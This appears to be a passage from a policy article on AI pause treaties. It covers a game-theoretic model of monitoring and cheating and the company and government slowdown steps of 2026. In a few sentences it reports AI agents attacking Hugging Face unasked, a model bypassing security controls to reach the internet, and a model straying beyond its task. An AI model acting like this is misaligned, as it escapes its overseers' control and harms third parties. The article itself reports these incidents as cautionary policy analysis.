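Barnett advises acting early because nobody will recognise the point of no return until it has passed. On its own, that argument could justify a restriction at any time, including years before one was needed. It is more persuasive for the modest measures he recommends, which would not stop anyone from developing AI. Governments could require chips to report their location securely, make companies disclose dangerous capabilities, and encourage small customers to rent computing over the internet instead of buying chips.

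He also wants to keep chip manufacturing concentrated, partly through export controls on chipmaking machinery. The controls slow the spread of chip factories for now, but they could backfire because they also give China a strong reason to build a supply chain that outsiders can't inspect.

### Why inspectors must find cheating early

In the simple calculation for weapons treaties, cheating was not worth the risk if inspectors were likely enough to catch it. If the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, inspectors would also have to catch cheating early, because a country that had already gained a decisive advantage from a secret project would keep it after being discovered.

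*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models how long a country that halts AI development would keep its lead. In the model, the follower starts six months behind. At first, 81% of its progress comes from learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up, twice the leader's original lead.

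If both countries pause, the capability gap stays the same, but Gan assumes that both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months. The later the follower starts cheating, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. This shortens the leader's response window, the time it has to discover the follower's project and restart its own.

He then gives each country a score for every outcome. Mutual restraint scores C = 2.5, cheating without an answer from the other side T = 3.2, a race R = 1, and waiting while the other side advances 0.6. Without inspectors this is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that inspectors find a secret project at an average rate of m times a month, and that the response window lasts w months. They catch a cheat in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). The other side then restarts, and the cheat gets only the score for a race. Complying is at least as good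 as cheating when

m ≥ ln[(T − R)/(C − R)]/w,

which is 0.383/w with these scores. A window half as long therefore needs twice as much monitoring.

In Gan's model, the agreement also requires each country to give up 27m points, and neither will give up more than the 1.5 points it gains by cooperating instead of racing. This limits m to 0.056, so the agreement can work only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

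| Month of the pause | Response window | Monitoring needed (m) | Score for restraint after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, restraint scores less than the 1 point that a race would bring, so both sides would rather race than go on paying the inspectors. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. That date moves a great deal when Gan changes one assumption at a time:

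| Change | Last month in which the agreement can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never works |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never works |

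The last row is most relevant to the real United States and China if China obtains more chips. A follower that has equal computing power and is six months behind needs only 4.4 months to catch up. An agreement becomes possible again if monitoring costs half as much.

Gan chose the scores and the cost of monitoring as illustrations, so 18.9 months is not a forecast. His model also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In his example, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule after three years and still reaches the most advanced stage first. If all that counts is reaching that stage first, the follower gains nothing by cheating this way.

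Even when deterrence works in the model, a country that cheated anyway would also have a good chance of success. At the start of the pause, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating not worth the risk, but 68% of attempts would still succeed. Even if both countries spent as much as they were willing to, inspectors would miss about half. Deterrence therefore offers little protection against a government that misjudges its odds, though it might be enough for one that weighs them calmly.

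The general result is more reliable than the dates. The window shrinks because computing power keeps growing, so a treaty that also limited the number of new chips would make it shrink more slowly. Scher and colleagues would track new chips but not necessarily reduce their production. Their ban on research would also help, because a secret project could not borrow new methods from an open scientific community. They want a halt that can last for decades. By Gan's reasoning, that would require either monitoring that becomes much cheaper over time or a cap on the number of chips.

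Fear of catastrophe gives both sides a reason to sign an agreement, but too much fear can weaken the threat that enforces it. Gan found this in a more frightening scenario, where a race carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leader would then rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching its rival cheating. The rival can see this, so the threat to restart no longer deters it. After six months of safety research, a race becomes less deadly and the threat becomes believable, but the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

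### What companies and governments did in 2026

While researchers were designing treaties, AI companies began to hold back some of their own work.

| Month | Step | Whom it bound | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate | Nobody, since it removed a limit | No end date |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models | OpenAI | Until it trusted its new safeguards |
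| September | OpenAI shelved the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | No date given |
| September | The White House and six companies signed an accord on AI safety | The six companies, with no legal force | No end date |
| September | The United States and China agreed to report AI incidents and hold talks | Both governments, with no limit on development | No end date |
| November | Anthropic postponed training its next model | Anthropic | At least six weeks |

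Anthropic's February decision shows how competition can lead a company to abandon a promise it made alone. Semafor reported that under the new policy the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Such a lead is rare. Freedom Bunker quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, as saying that the top American developers are seldom more than a few months apart.

By September Amodei had decided that the whole industry was moving too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had begun to speed up AI research, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. The essay proposes three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, democratic countries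 would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and their governments would then try to reach an agreement with China. Anthropic committed only to the first. The essay also links its goal to "Pacing the Frontier", a non-binding open letter.

OpenAI's pause began that month, after one of its models bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. The pause covered the training and evaluation of most of its capable models and put the company at a competitive disadvantage, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* Reuters reported that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of its task. Keeping a finished model off the market protects customers, but the company must still guard the model's weights.

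Fear of catastrophe put AI at the top of the agenda when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed only to a channel for reporting incidents and to further talks. A White House accord signed a few days later calls for companies to have internal controls and an outside auditor. Neither arrangement limits AI training.

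On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation and described what Anthropic had done by itself. The company had moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the delay a precaution and said no security incident had caused it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller experiments continued and will make up some of the lost time. Dozens of engineers moved from improving the models to making them safe, and more than a hundred others were to follow.

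Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on better models for 14 days after training it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who wants a complete stop, was almost speechless at how little this was. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models might lead to dangerous superintelligence, in which case the 14-day waits would add 12 weeks in total. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add a year or more over six generations.

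There is little sign that rivals slowed down in response, and no competitor is known to have postponed a model because Anthropic or OpenAI did. Freedom Bunker, a site that mocks Amodei's proposal, points out that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Those releases are weak evidence about whether rivals slowed their training in response, because companies finish training a model before they release it, and Anthropic had not yet announced its delay.

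Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match a less demanding step, Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, and the White House accord recommended something similar. Amodei calls such imitation a "race to the top". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race towards superintelligence to set the example, which encourages others to race too. So far the evidence from 2026 fits both views. Companies have copied precautions that take little time, but each has borne the consequences of its own delays.

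### Making the limits compulsory

Amodei agrees that voluntary steps are not enough, since one careless company could endanger everybody. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the law he wants. Frontier companies would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it, let outsiders test it and admit permanent evaluators. Regulators could block a release or a training run. The law would also require the 60-to-90-day wait and bar companies from training or using models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match.

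Amodei prefers those ability thresholds to caps on computing power. Thresholds would allow large models that are harmless while still restricting small dangerous ones. But inspectors can count chips before training begins, whereas they can measure a model's ability only after at least some training. If Peter Barnett is right that nobody can verifiably delete a dangerous model, a test showing that a model is dangerous would come too late. Thresholds would have to be set well below the dangerous level, and Amodei gives no figures for them.

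OpenAI's Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how far superintelligence can exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improve. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that they would measure ability by how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that laboratories calculate this differently, which makes comparison hard. Altman and Brockman didn't say what the government's role would be or what would happen to a company that broke the limit.

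Competitors may not be free to agree to develop products more slowly, because such an agreement could look like an illegal cartel. UA.News says OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether this kind of agreement would be lawful. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, Amodei thinks companies may need limited exemptions from antitrust law.

A law that binds only one country may also do harm. Gan tested a rule much like the waiting period, under which researchers must use a model some months older than the newest. With no rival, the rule cut the leading country's risk of catastrophe from 75% to 68%. With a foreign rival racing, it raised the worldwide risk from 80% to 87%, because it slowed the leader most in the late, dangerous stage, when the rival could catch up. Spreading the slowdown over the whole period, with a quarter of all computing going to safety,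 cut the risk to 41%. These figures come from an invented scenario, and Gan's delay is longer than Anthropic's, but they suggest that the timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its length.

### Whether to ban superintelligence

Some people think pacing does not address the main danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the institute where Scher and Barnett work, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would cause human extinction. They would ban anyone from keeping more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring, and would have governments destroy a data centre whose owners refused to comply.

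Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, who helped found the Future of Life Institute, also want a prohibition but would allow much more. In its statement of October 2025, the institute asks for a ban on superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it is safe and strong public support for building it. Scher and colleagues report that tens of thousands of people signed. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposed capping training at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times the limit in the draft treaty, and putting the effort into AI tools that people can control. In Congress, Senator Bernie Sanders has gone further by proposing a permanent ban and a new government department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

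Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan, debated Tegmark that November. He objected that nobody has defined superintelligence well enough to ban it without also banning useful systems. He also feared what governments would do with the power to license such a general technology. The administration's plan was titled *Winning the Race*, and Trump said in September 2026 that the United States would not put on the brakes. Jensen Huang also opposes a slowdown, according to UA.News, though his company, Nvidia, sells the chips used for AI.

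Much of this dispute is about facts. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. If he accepted Yudkowsky and Soares's claims about present methods, he would apparently have to agree with them about stopping. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10% or more if machines came to outperform people at everything. Few of them would share the near-certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares, and many would find Ball's confidence just as hard to accept.

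The two sides also disagree about whether China would keep an agreement. Scher and colleagues believe that leaders who understood the danger would want to stop. Amodei says stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build AI first. An expert quoted in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Talks about inspection would test these claims with little downside, since a government that rejected every form of inspection would reveal a good deal about its intentions.

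Better evidence would not settle every disagreement. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, but Bostrom's calculations show that someone who gives great weight to the people who will die of disease during a pause could accept it. How much risk is worth taking to avoid Chinese dominance depends on how bad one thinks that would be. Ball and Scher could agree on the odds of disaster and still disagree about how much surveillance is acceptable to reduce them. Scher and colleagues answer that the alternative is worse for liberty, because between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence.

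Carlsmith's position requires less agreement than the others. He wants governments and companies to build the ability to stop, whether or not they decide to use it. Someone who puts the danger at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both want inspectors who can tell training from inference, and both would regret losing the chance to track the chips. The objection is that a government able to halt AI development could also halt only its critics' projects, or take over the most powerful system for itself. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI and not at all about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Carlsmith's suggestion of several independent oversight bodies partly answers this objection, but nobody has yet tried it on AI.
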